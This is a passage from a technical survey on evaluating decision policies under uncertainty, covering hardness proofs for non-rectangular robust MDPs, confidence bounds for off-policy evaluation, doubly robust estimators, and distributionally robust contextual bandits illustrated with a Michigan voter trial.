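Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that computing a policy's worst-case value is NP-hard when the uncertainty set may be any polytope, which is a bounded set defined by linear constraints. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, because one would yield efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a system of linear constraints has a whole-number solution. Grand-Clément presents a simpler proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start.

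In one example, the states are the n vertices of a directed graph. There is only one action, so there is only one policy. The adversary may choose as the transition matrix any doubly stochastic matrix that puts probability only on the graph's edges. The columns of such a matrix must sum to 1, as well as the rows, and the column constraint links the transition probabilities of different states. The process starts at a vertex s₀. Each visit to s₀ gives a reward of 1 and visits to all other vertices give 0, so the adversary tries to keep the process away from s₀ for as long as possible.

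Let τ be the random number of steps before the process returns to s₀. Each return starts the process afresh, so V = 1 + E[γ^τ]V, and therefore

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

Under a doubly stochastic matrix, the process spends equal time, in the long run, in all the states it can reach from s₀. The average return time is therefore the number of these states, which is at most n. Because γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is at least γ raised to the average of τ (Jensen's inequality). Together these facts give

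$$V\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

with equality only if the process always takes exactly n steps to return.

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can follow it and reach this bound. Conversely, suppose some permitted matrix reaches the bound. By Birkhoff's theorem, this doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which divides the vertices into separate cycles. If the cycle through s₀ in any of these permutations had fewer than n steps, the process would have some chance of following it and returning early. That contradicts a return time of exactly n, so the cycle visits all n vertices and is Hamiltonian. Deciding whether the worst-case value is at most 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

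With four vertices and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 2.908. If the edges only allow the process to alternate between s₀ and one neighbour, the value is 5.263. With 100 vertices, however, the threshold is 1.0000266, and a cycle that misses one vertex gives 1.0000295. This proof therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm accurate to, say, three decimal places.

Another proof in Grand-Clément's notes, found by OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows that the problem remains hard even when a small error is permitted. Every state has the same unknown distribution over next states, and a move earns 1 unless it follows an edge of an undirected graph. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest clique, the largest group of vertices that are all joined to one another. With γ = 1/2 and no reward on the first step, the worst-case value is one divided by the size of that clique. The values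 for cliques of size k and k + 1 differ by about 1/k², so even an algorithm with running time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, could be used to find the largest clique in polynomial time. The problem is hard even though the uncertainty set is r-rectangular with a single factor, because the rewards depend on the next state.

### One shared number is easy, many are not

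Despite these results, a single unknown number is not difficult to handle. If p is the only unknown, an analyst can evaluate the policy for many values of p and look for the lowest result. To get a guaranteed bound, the analyst can divide the range of p into slices, solve a rectangular problem for each slice, and take the lowest answer. Within each problem, the adversary may still choose different values of p in different states, but only from that slice.

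In the drug example, the bound for the coin-toss policy is 0.25 − w/2, where w is the width of a slice. The bound is −0.25 with one slice, 0.20 with ten, and 0.245 with 100. The method becomes impractical as the number of shared quantities grows, since ten slices for each of ten quantities make ten billion rectangular problems.

### Searching for the worst kernel

For larger problems, Li and colleagues search the uncertainty set directly using projected Langevin dynamics. This method repeatedly changes the kernel in the direction that most worsens the policy's performance, adds random noise, and moves the kernel back into the set if it has left. The noise lets the search escape from kernels that are only locally the worst. The method can find the global worst case, but Li and colleagues describe it as inefficient.

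They also offer a faster deterministic method, whose error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. For rectangular sets, it reaches any accuracy ε in a number of iterations proportional to S²/ε², where S is the number of states. A third algorithm searches for the best policy and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. Each iteration has to evaluate the current policy in the worst case, so the running time can be long even when the number of iterations is modest.

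Even if a search stops early, the policy's value under any kernel it has found is an upper limit on the worst-case value, because that kernel belongs to the uncertainty set. The rectangular bound is a lower limit. The exact answer hardly matters if these limits are close. If they are far apart, reporting the search result alone as a guarantee would be a mistake, because a worse kernel may exist.

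### A single budget for the whole kernel

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets in which one limit β applies to the L_p distance between the whole kernel and the nominal one. For p = 2, this is Euclidean distance. This p is unrelated to the drug's probability. The proof by Wiesemann and colleagues needs many linear constraints, so it does not cover these sets.

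Their main idea is to divide the budget among the rows first. Each division b gives an sa-rectangular set, and the original set is the union of all of these. The worst kernel within each one changes all rows in the same direction k, by the amounts in b. This leads to a formula that uses only quantities from the nominal model:

$$\min_U V(\pi,U)=V(\pi,P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{(k\cdot v)\,(d\cdot b)}{1+\gamma\,k\cdot v_b}.$$

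Here v is the policy's nominal value in each state, d is its discounted number of visits to each state and action, and v_b is the policy's value if b is the reward. The L_p norm of b is at most β, the norm of k is at most 1, and the entries of k sum to 0. The adversary does the most damage by concentrating the budget on rows that the policy visits often and moving probability from high-value states to low-value ones. The denominator accounts for how the changes alter later visits.

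To see how much sharing a budget matters, suppose the machine from the earlier sections can now be repaired. It fails with probability 0.1 per step, and a failed machine works again at the next step with probability 0.5. The adversary may raise the failure probability and lower the repair probability, as long as the squares of the two changes add up to at most 0.05².

| Adversary | Value of a working machine |
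|---|---|
| None | 8.594 |
| One budget for both rows | 8.013 |
| Rectangular set, full budget for each row | 7.891 |

The adversary uses most of the shared budget to raise the probability of failure by 0.049, and lowers the probability of repair by only 0.012. The rectangular set overstates the loss by about a fifth.

For small Euclidean budgets, giving every row the full budget multiplies the loss by at most about the square root of the number of rows, though this is still a factor of up to ten for 100 rows. Kumar and colleagues argue against rectangular sets because the smallest one containing a Euclidean ball can have exponentially more volume, but that comparison makes the increase in loss sound larger than it is.

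They call these problems "potentially tractable", which is a fair description. The hardness proof does not apply here, but that does not prove that a fast algorithm exists, and the formula still requires a joint search over b and k. Kumar and colleagues report that their algorithms greatly outperform brute-force search. They also assume that β is small enough to keep every probability nonnegative. This assumption fails for any positive β if a transition has nominal probability zero, so it excludes the original machine, which never recovers from a failure.

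### A limited number of bad steps

Another way to restrict the adversary is to limit how often it may depart from the nominal kernel, which Grand-Clément describes as the "lightning does not strike twice" model. Dynamic programming can solve this model exactly if the state also includes the number of departures remaining. With a limit of k departures, this multiplies the number of states by k + 1.

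Suppose the original machine's risk of failure may double from 0.1 to 0.2, but only on a limited number of steps. Its nominal value of 5.263 drops to 4.789 with one such step and to 4.448 with two, and approaches 3.571 as the limit increases. This model suits rare shocks such as power cuts, but not a drug that is weaker than expected, because the weakness affects every dose. Choosing an optimal policy also requires the decision-maker to know how many such steps have already happened, which may be unrealistic, although this knowledge isn't needed to evaluate a fixed policy that ignores the count.

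### Choosing a set

A rectangular set is usually the best starting point, because it takes little computation to solve and its bound remains valid when the states are linked. If a treatment is acceptable even under that bound, the analyst doesn't need to model the link. Otherwise, the analyst can check whether the worst rows require incompatible values of the shared quantity. Slicing works well for one or two physical quantities, such as friction or drug strength. When the link comes from sampling error spread over many states, a single budget or a search with bounds on both sides is more practical.

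If the shared quantity stays fixed after deployment, the decision-maker can also learn about it. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an actuator with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true slip. Any single calibration has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. A portfolio of three, with the best one selected during use, reduces this to 1/16, not counting losses incurred while finding out which calibration is best.

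Modelling a link also carries a risk, because it shrinks the uncertainty set. If frail patients absorb the drug differently, it could act strongly in them and weakly in sturdy patients. The coin-toss policy would then be worth −0.25, even though its guaranteed value under the linked set was 0.25. An analyst who is unsure whether the link holds should keep the rectangular bound.

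## Confidence intervals when the environment stays the same

If the records are complete and the kernel will not change after deployment, sampling error is the only source of doubt about a policy's value. High-confidence off-policy evaluation handles this case by using data from other policies to calculate a lower bound that the target policy's value exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed such a bound for online advertising, where companies want evidence that a new policy is better before they use it on customers.

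### Reweighting whole episodes

Their method rests on importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely it would have been under the target policy. Let G be the total discounted reward of an episode with T steps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let π_b be the behaviour policy. The weighted return is

$$X=G\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

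The average of X over many episodes is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. The kernel does not appear in the formula because an episode's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. They cancel only if the target policy will face the same kernel as the behaviour policy did.

The drawback is that the weights can become very large. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possible actions at each, the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy is deterministic. On average, only one episode in 1,024 matches all ten of the target policy's actions. That episode has a weight of 1,024, and all the others have a weight of 0. With 10,000 episodes, the estimate depends on about ten of them.

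Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence limit for the mean of n independent quantities between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V\ge \bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here b is 1,024, so with 10,000 episodes the 95% lower limit is about 12.5 below the estimate. A margin that wide is useless for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 157 million episodes.

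The problem gets worse with longer episodes. With 20 steps, the weight of a matching episode exceeds a million, and there is a 99% chance that 10,000 episodes contain no match. Every weighted return would then be 0, so an interval based on their sample variance would have zero width, whatever the policy's true value.

### Limiting the largest weights

Thomas and colleagues choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return above c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower limit for the mean of the truncated returns is also a lower limit for the policy's value. If Ȳ is the sample mean of the truncated returns and s² their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

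$$V\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

A high threshold makes the last term large, but a low one discards much of the policy's measured value. Because the threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

In the ten-step example, suppose that following the target policy always earns 0.5. With 100,000 episodes and a threshold of 512, a typical sample gives a lower limit of 0.32, while Hoeffding's inequality gives −3.46. With 10,000 episodes, both limits are negative.

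Thomas and colleagues compared several inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build momentum to climb a hill. They used 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion.

| Inequality | 95% lower limit | How extreme returns enter |
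|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 | Through the chosen threshold |
| Anderson | 0.055 | Through the largest observed return |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 | Through the largest possible return, divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Through the largest possible return, divided by √n |

For the advertising experiment, they fitted a simulator to data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per episode, and each click earned a reward of 1. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the proposed policy 0.086. Using 2 million episodes from the existing policy, they calculated a lower limit of 0.077 for the proposed one, just enough to conclude that it was better. With 5 million episodes, the limit rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's limit never rose above −22.

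Each of these limits has a 5% chance of error on its own. A company could test a policy after 2 million episodes and again after 5 million, and deploy it if either test succeeded, but its chance of error would then be up to 10%. Rules for replacing a policy have to account for repeated tests.

This bound holds for any sample size and needs no model of the environment. It requires independent episodes, bounded rewards and known behaviour probabilities. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the target policy would take, the estimate is too low on average, so the lower limit remains valid.

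However, the bound needs a great deal of data. In a comparison in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), it stayed near zero, and a tight limit could have required about 10 million episodes. The competing method gave much tighter limits by restricting how quickly the Q-function can change between similar states and actions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also reports tighter limits, assuming that the true Q-function belongs to a class of functions chosen by the analyst. Either method's limits may be wrong if its assumption is false.

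### Reusing transitions

The weights grow with the length of the episode, a problem called the curse of horizon. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that it also affects estimators other than importance sampling. If transitions may depend on the whole history, even the best well-behaved estimator can have infinite variance when the process never ends. In the coin-toss example, the lowest possible variance is a sum whose terms change by a factor of 2γ² per step, as long as rewards or transitions remain random. The sum is infinite for any discount factor γ above about 0.71.

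In an MDP, the analyst can do better by reusing a transition from any episode that passed through the same state. Suppose the actions in the coin-toss example do not affect the next state. Half of the records at each step then contain the target policy's action, and these are useful even if the rest of the episode does not match. For N episodes of T steps, Kallus and Uehara show that the best achievable mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/(NT) instead of 1/N. Even one long episode can be enough if the influence of earlier states fades over time.

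Fitted Q-evaluation is one way to reuse transitions. It starts with any guess for the target policy's Q-function and computes r + γv̂(s′) for every recorded transition, where v̂(s′) is the average of the current guess over the target policy's actions in s′. It then fits a new Q-function that predicts these numbers from s and a, and repeats. The estimated value of the target policy is the average of the final v̂ over the starting states. The analyst does not need to know the behaviour policy.

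If the Q-function is a table, this gives the same answer as estimating the kernel by counting transitions and then solving the Bellman equation. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Hao and colleagues (2021). *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that the estimate can still be biased in small samples, because the value is not a linear function of the kernel. For example, the original machine earns 1 per working step and fails with probability 0.1. With ten recorded working steps, the observed failure rate is correct on average, but the estimated value averages 6.40 instead of 5.263. This bias disappears with more data, unlike the bias from a regression model that cannot represent the true Q-function.

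Another approach estimates the density ratio w(s, a), which is the target policy's discounted share of visits to a state and action divided by their share of the data. The value is then a weighted average of recorded rewards:

$$V=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\,r\big]$$

The analyst cannot observe the target policy's visits, but they must satisfy a balance condition. For any function f of the state,

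$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\,(f(s)-\gamma f(s'))\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[f(s_0)]$$

An analyst can therefore look for a w that satisfies this equation for many functions f. For the machine, suppose the data contain only steps where the machine works, and let f be 1 for a working machine and 0 for a failed one. The equation becomes w(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1, so w is about 0.526 and the value is about 10 × 0.526 = 5.26.

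Density ratios avoid multiplying weights over an episode, but they cannot make up for missing data. If the target policy often visits states that rarely appear in the data, w is still very large in those states. If the state has to include the entire history, the ratios can grow as quickly as the original importance weights.

### The doubly robust estimator

Both methods depend on a nuisance function, meaning a function that the analyst must estimate on the way to the quantity of interest. The doubly robust estimator of Kallus and Uehara combines the two. In the notation used here, it is

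$$\hat V=\mathbb E[\hat v(s_0)]+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(s_i,a_i)\big[r_i+\gamma\hat v(s_i')-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big]$$

The first term is the estimate from the fitted Q-function, and the second corrects it. For each transition, the expression in square brackets compares the fitted Q-function with the recorded reward and next state. The density ratio gives more weight to transitions that are more common under the target policy than in the data.

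Suppose an analyst wrongly estimates the value of a working machine as 4. The average difference in the square brackets is then 1 + 0.81 × 4 − 4 = 0.24. With the correct density ratio of 0.526, the correction is 10 × 0.526 × 0.24 = 1.263, which brings the estimate to the true value of 5.263. If the density ratio is 10% too high, the estimate is 5.389. This is only 2.4% too high, the product of the 10% error in the density ratio and the 24% error in the Q-function.

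The general formula has the same structure. For fixed estimates of w and Q, the bias is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[(\hat w-w)(s,a)\,\big\{\gamma(\hat v-v)(s')-(\hat Q-Q)(s,a)\big\}\Big]$$

The bias is a product of two factors, so it is zero if either the density ratio or the Q-function is correct. The estimator therefore converges to the true value if the estimate of either function converges to the true function. It is also orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the two functions have only a second-order effect on the result. For processes with a fixed number of steps, *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) derives the bias as a sum of similar products, with terms for each step.

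An earlier doubly robust estimator, from Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), combines a Q-function with ordinary importance weights, which still grow with the length of the episode. "Robust" here means robust to errors in the nuisance functions. None of these estimators protects against a change in the environment, although Bennett and colleagues later adapted the idea to worst-case values.

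### Cross-fitting and Wald intervals

A flexible model can fit the noise in its training data. If the same transitions were used to fit the Q-function and compute the correction, the differences in the square brackets could come out too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data in half, fitting the nuisance functions on each half, and applying each fit only to the other half, so every transition still contributes to the final estimate.

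With a single long episode, the two halves would not be independent. Kallus and Uehara instead divide the episode into four blocks and evaluate each block with functions fitted on a block that is not next to it. This works if distant parts of the episode are nearly independent.

If both nuisance estimates converge, and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimator is approximately normal in large samples. Its variance is then the lowest that any regular estimator can achieve. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, which is slow enough to allow many machine-learning methods. A 95% Wald interval is

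$$\hat V\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation of the individual correction terms, including the factor 1/(1 − γ).

For the machine, σ is about 7.48. With 10,000 recorded working steps, a typical interval runs from 5.12 to 5.41, the same as the interval calculated from the failure rate in the first section. With 100 steps, it runs from 3.80 to 6.73, compared with 4.12 to 7.30 from the earlier calculation. Both methods are standard large-sample approximations, and their disagreement suggests that 100 steps are too few to rely on either.

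A doubly robust estimate still converges if only the Q-function or only the density ratio is right, but the Wald interval may not have the stated coverage. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, describes additional bias corrections for when the nuisance estimates converge too slowly.

Jiang and Li write that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead. These are reasonable for a large dataset that covers the target policy well, but the resulting interval may be misleading if the dataset is small and has a few very large weights.

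### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by creating many artificial datasets, computing the policy's value from each, and measuring how much the results vary. The simplest version creates each dataset by drawing whole episodes from the original data with replacement. Hanna, Stone and Niekum's *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier work in which bootstrapping importance-weighted returns improved data efficiency by an order of magnitude over concentration inequalities, which include the bounds of Hoeffding and of Thomas and colleagues. The bootstrap's confidence limits were only approximate, however.

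Drawing individual transitions instead of episodes can give the wrong answer, because transitions in the same episode depend on one another. But drawing whole episodes requires complete records and makes poor use of small datasets. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating the kernel and rewards from all the available transitions, then generating new episodes from this estimated model. Their method can use fragments of episodes and produce sequences of states that no single recorded episode contains.

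The intervals provably reach their stated coverage as the number of episodes grows, for both on-policy and off-policy evaluation. In simulations, the method gave tighter intervals and more accurate variance estimates in most settings. The theory covers processes with a fixed number of steps and with state and action sets small enough to list in a table, but the kernel may differ from step to step.

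A model-based bootstrap cannot generate an event that is missing from the data. With ten recorded working steps, there is a 35% chance that the data contain no failures. In that case the estimated failure probability is 0, so every artificial dataset is free of failures and the interval collapses to the single value 10, while the true value is 5.263. Handling rare but serious events requires either much more data or a method that allows for outcomes not yet seen.

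Some newer methods, including *PERRY* (2025) by Mandyam and colleagues, add auxiliary data, such as trajectories from a generative model, to make value estimates more accurate. These data may be biased, so *PERRY*'s interval for the average value uses ideas from doubly robust estimation to correct for this bias with real records, which still describe only the past environment.

### The worst case over a confidence region

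Robust MDPs offer another route to a lower limit, which the first section mentioned briefly. If an uncertainty set 𝒰, built from the data, contains the true kernel P with probability at least 1 − δ, then

$$\Pr\Big(\inf_{U\in\mathcal U}V(\pi,U)\le V(\pi,P)\Big)\ge1-\delta$$

For a machine with no failures in ten steps, an exact 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.259. The corresponding lower limit on the machine's value is 3.00, which is far more sensible than the bootstrap limit of 10.

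The same set works for every policy at once, which is useful if the analyst also uses the data to choose the policy. When a policy is chosen because it has the highest estimated value among many candidates, that estimate is probably inflated by chance, so an ordinary interval that ignores the selection is too optimistic. Shi notes that nearly all the interval methods in the survey assume that the target policy is known in advance.

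However, a simple confidence region can be very pessimistic. If the kernel has 100 rows, the analyst can give each row a 99.95% region, so that all 100 regions contain the true rows with probability at least 95%. A rectangular adversary can then choose the worst point in every region, even though sampling error would hardly ever push all 100 rows in the most harmful direction at once. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds a separate set around the empirical distribution for each state in this way.

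*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the non-rectangular set from the previous section, which puts a single limit ρ on the sum of all rows' divergences, each weighted by that row's share of the data. A row with no data is therefore unrestricted. The lower confidence limit is the target policy's worst value over this set.

The paper proves that, apart from factors that matter less as n grows, the probability of this lower limit exceeding the true value falls at least as fast as e^(−ρn), where n is the number of recorded steps. It also proves that this limit is the least conservative, meaning the highest, that any estimator can give if it uses only the observed transition frequencies, satisfies a mild continuity condition and meets the same error standard for every possible kernel.

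The theorem concerns the long-run average reward, not the discounted reward. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a kernel under which the process can reach every state from every other, and policies that take every action with positive probability. The data can be a single trajectory, and the analyst does not need to know the behaviour policy.

The optimality theorem does not make this lower limit the best possible 95% limit. The theorem applies to a fixed ρ, so the probability of error falls exponentially as data accumulate, but the uncertainty set does not shrink to a single kernel and the lower limit can stay well below the true value. For a fixed 95% level, ρ would have to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, which the theorem does not cover.

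Its guarantee for finite samples is also very loose. With S states and A actions per state, ρ must exceed (SA)² ln(n + 1)/n for the guarantee to be useful. The paper's experiment has 25 states, four actions and at most 2,000 steps, so this threshold is at least 38. The largest ρ in the experiment is 0.01, so the evidence that the method works at this scale comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

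The experiment uses a five-by-five grid. The behaviour policy chooses one direction 90% of the time and another less than once in a thousand steps, while the target policy chooses all four equally often. At the same observed rate of overestimation, the new method predicted higher rewards than both an estimator based on density ratios and another robust method. However, each sample size had only 20 trajectories, so one trajectory changes the observed rate by five percentage points.

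The set is also not rectangular, so finding its worst kernel may require the slow random search described in the previous section. If that search stops too early, the statistical guarantee does not cover its result.

### Whether the past describes the future

Methods that reuse transitions require a state that contains all the relevant history. Shi illustrates this with hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. Two statistical tests rejected the Markov assumption (that the current state is enough to predict the next one) when the state covered only the most recent hour, but did not reject it when the state covered four hours. A policy learned with four hours of history had an estimated return of −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour, where 0 would mean glucose always stayed in the normal range. Importance sampling over whole episodes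 does not need the Markov assumption, which makes it attractive when episodes are short.

Other tests can detect whether the kernel changed during data collection, but not whether it will stay the same afterwards. Importance sampling assumes it will, so that the transition probabilities cancel. Fitted Q-evaluation, density ratios and the doubly robust estimator make the same assumption when they learn from recorded transitions. The bootstrap reproduces the past kernel, and a confidence region is designed to contain that kernel.

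## One-decision problems in which the population changes

A policy can also fail because the people it is applied to differ from those in the records. The simplest setting for studying this is a contextual bandit, in which each person gets a single decision and there is no next state. A person arrives with covariates X, such as age and medical history, the policy chooses an action, and a reward Y follows.

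Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, consider a company that has learned which products to recommend to American customers and now enters Europe. The mix of ages and incomes will be different there (covariate shift), and a European may want different things from an American of the same age and income (concept drift). The company knows neither change in advance.

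### A ball around the whole population

The uncertainty set contains every joint distribution of covariates and rewards whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal one is at most ρ. The worst-case value is the policy's lowest average reward over this set.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are younger and half are older, and the treatments a policy chooses succeed for 90% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones. With a reward of 1 for success, the policy's value is 0.7, and its worst-case value with ρ = 0.1 is 0.485. The adversary makes every failure 1.72 times as likely and every success 0.69 times as likely, which changes both the population and the outcomes. The share of older patients rises to 60%, and the success rates fall to 78% for younger patients and 29% for older ones.

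To estimate the worst case from n records, Blanchet and colleagues combine importance weights with the dual formula for Kullback-Leibler sets. For a deterministic target policy π and a known behaviour policy π_b, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\sup_{\lambda>0}\big\{-\lambda\ln\hat W(\lambda)-\lambda\rho\big\},\qquad \hat W(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-Y_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\pi_b(A_i\mid X_i)}.$$

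The function of λ is concave, so Newton's method finds its maximum quickly.

The estimator must divide by the sum of the weights. The weights have an expected value of 1, but their average in a given sample can be lower. If it falls below e^(−ρ), which is 0.905 for ρ = 0.1, the undivided version grows without limit as λ increases. The weights must also stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues point out that an estimator that puts them inside does not converge to the worst-case value. The worst case depends on the whole distribution of rewards, and weighting each reward gives the right average but the wrong distribution, because every record that does not match the target policy becomes a zero.

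Their central limit theorem says that √n times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lambda^2}{W^2}\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{\big(e^{-Y/\lambda}-W\big)^2}{\pi_b(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right],\qquad W=\mathbb E\big[e^{-Y/\lambda}\big],$$

where Y is the reward under the target policy and λ is the best value in the dual formula. The theorem requires that there are no unobserved confounders, that the behaviour policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability, and that rewards are bounded and every possible reward can occur for every kind of person.

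If the clinic used to choose between two treatments by tossing a coin, 1,000 records would give 95% intervals of about 0.485 ± 0.045 for the worst-case value and 0.700 ± 0.040 for the ordinary value. The worst-case value would therefore be only slightly harder to estimate.

### The Michigan voter trial

Blanchet and colleagues tested policies learned with this estimator on data from a trial with 180,002 Michigan voters before the August 2006 primary election. The trial randomly assigned ten in eighteen voters to receive nothing and two in eighteen to receive each of four letters. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest told people that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus an amount that rose from 0.30 for sending nothing to 0.38 for the strongest letter. These amounts were close to the average turnout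 under each action, so no action was much better than the others for everyone.

The voters lived in 101 cities. For each city in turn, Blanchet and colleagues learned a small decision tree from the other 100 cities and estimated its average reward in the one left out. The robust trees had about the same mean reward across cities as the ordinary tree and did better in the worst cities:

| Policy | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 20th percentile |
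|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0358 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0223 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0217 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0190 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0202 |

Some of this improvement may come from the way the experiment measured rewards. A matching record has a weight of 1.8 if the policy sends nothing and 9 if it sends a letter. The estimated reward of sending everyone the strongest letter is therefore more than twice as noisy as the estimate for sending nothing. A policy that sends fewer letters will have fewer very low scores, even if it is no safer.

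With ρ = 0.4, the tree assigned almost everyone to receive no letter. Blanchet and colleagues attribute this to the lower variation in rewards when no letter is sent. The size of the uncertainty set also matters. If turnout without a letter is about 30%, a divergence of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, is enough for the adversary to reduce turnout to zero. Once that is possible, the cheapest action looks best, and the analyst learns little about the letters.

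To find a reasonable radius, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the training cities and estimated the divergence between those cities and the rest. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. A radius of 0.2 may be too small for a single new city, because pooling voters from several cities partly cancels out the differences between them. They also suggest treating robustness as insurance, by deciding how much value to give up and then choosing the largest radius that keeps the loss within that limit.

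### When the behaviour policy is unknown

In the voter trial, the probability of each letter was known by design. Hospital or sales records usually don't include these probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them, and flexible machine-learning estimates converge slowly. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the weighting estimator then converges slowly too. Even with known probabilities, its variance is higher than necessary.

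Ordinary doubly robust estimation solves both problems by adding a regression that predicts the reward from the covariates and action. The worst case needs a different regression, because the dual formula averages e^(−Y/λ) instead of Y:

$$f_0(x,a;\lambda)=\mathbb E\big[e^{-Y/\lambda}\mid X=x,\,A=a\big]$$

The average reward is not enough to determine this function. A treatment that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability have the same mean, but at λ = 1 their values of f₀ are 0.607 and 0.684. Each λ defines a new regression, and the analyst does not know the best λ before solving the problem. A direct approach would therefore need a whole family of regressions, one for every possible λ. (If rewards are only ever 0 or 1, the probability of a 1 determines them all.)

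For evaluating one policy, Kallus and colleagues avoid most of this work. They use the weighting estimator on part of the data to get a rough value of λ, and then fit only two regressions at that value: f₀ and f₁, which predicts Y e^(−Y/λ). The second is needed because the best λ satisfies

$$-\ln W_0-\frac{W_1}{\lambda W_0}-\rho=0,$$

where W₀ and W₁ are the averages of e^(−Y/λ) and Y e^(−Y/λ) under the target policy. Doubly robust estimates of these two averages, computed with cross-fitting, then give a refined λ and the worst-case value. Including f₁ makes the estimator orthogonal, so fitting the regressions at a slightly wrong λ has little effect.

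The estimator is asymptotically normal, with the lowest possible variance, if the error in the behaviour policy multiplied by the combined error in the regressions and the first λ shrinks faster than 1/√n. In simulations with at least 10,000 records, it was competitive with methods that knew the behaviour policy. It could be less stable than simple weighting when a small sample, an unknown behaviour policy and a large radius were combined.

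Searching for the best policy still requires f₀ for the whole range of λ, because each candidate policy has its own best λ. Kallus and colleagues fit one random forest and use it to find past records similar to a given person and action. Averaging e^(−Y/λ) over those records gives f₀ for any λ. The running time grows with the square of the number of records. The learned policies improved the worst-case value by only about 1% at ρ = 0.1 and by less at larger radii. Kallus and colleagues recommend also learning a policy with simple weighting and comparing the two policies with the doubly robust estimator.

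### Prices

*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous decisions. If the target policy sets a price of $103.50, there may be no record with exactly that price, so the estimator gives weight to records with nearby prices, within a bandwidth h. Narrowing the bandwidth reduces bias but leaves fewer records, so the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(nh) instead of 1/√n.

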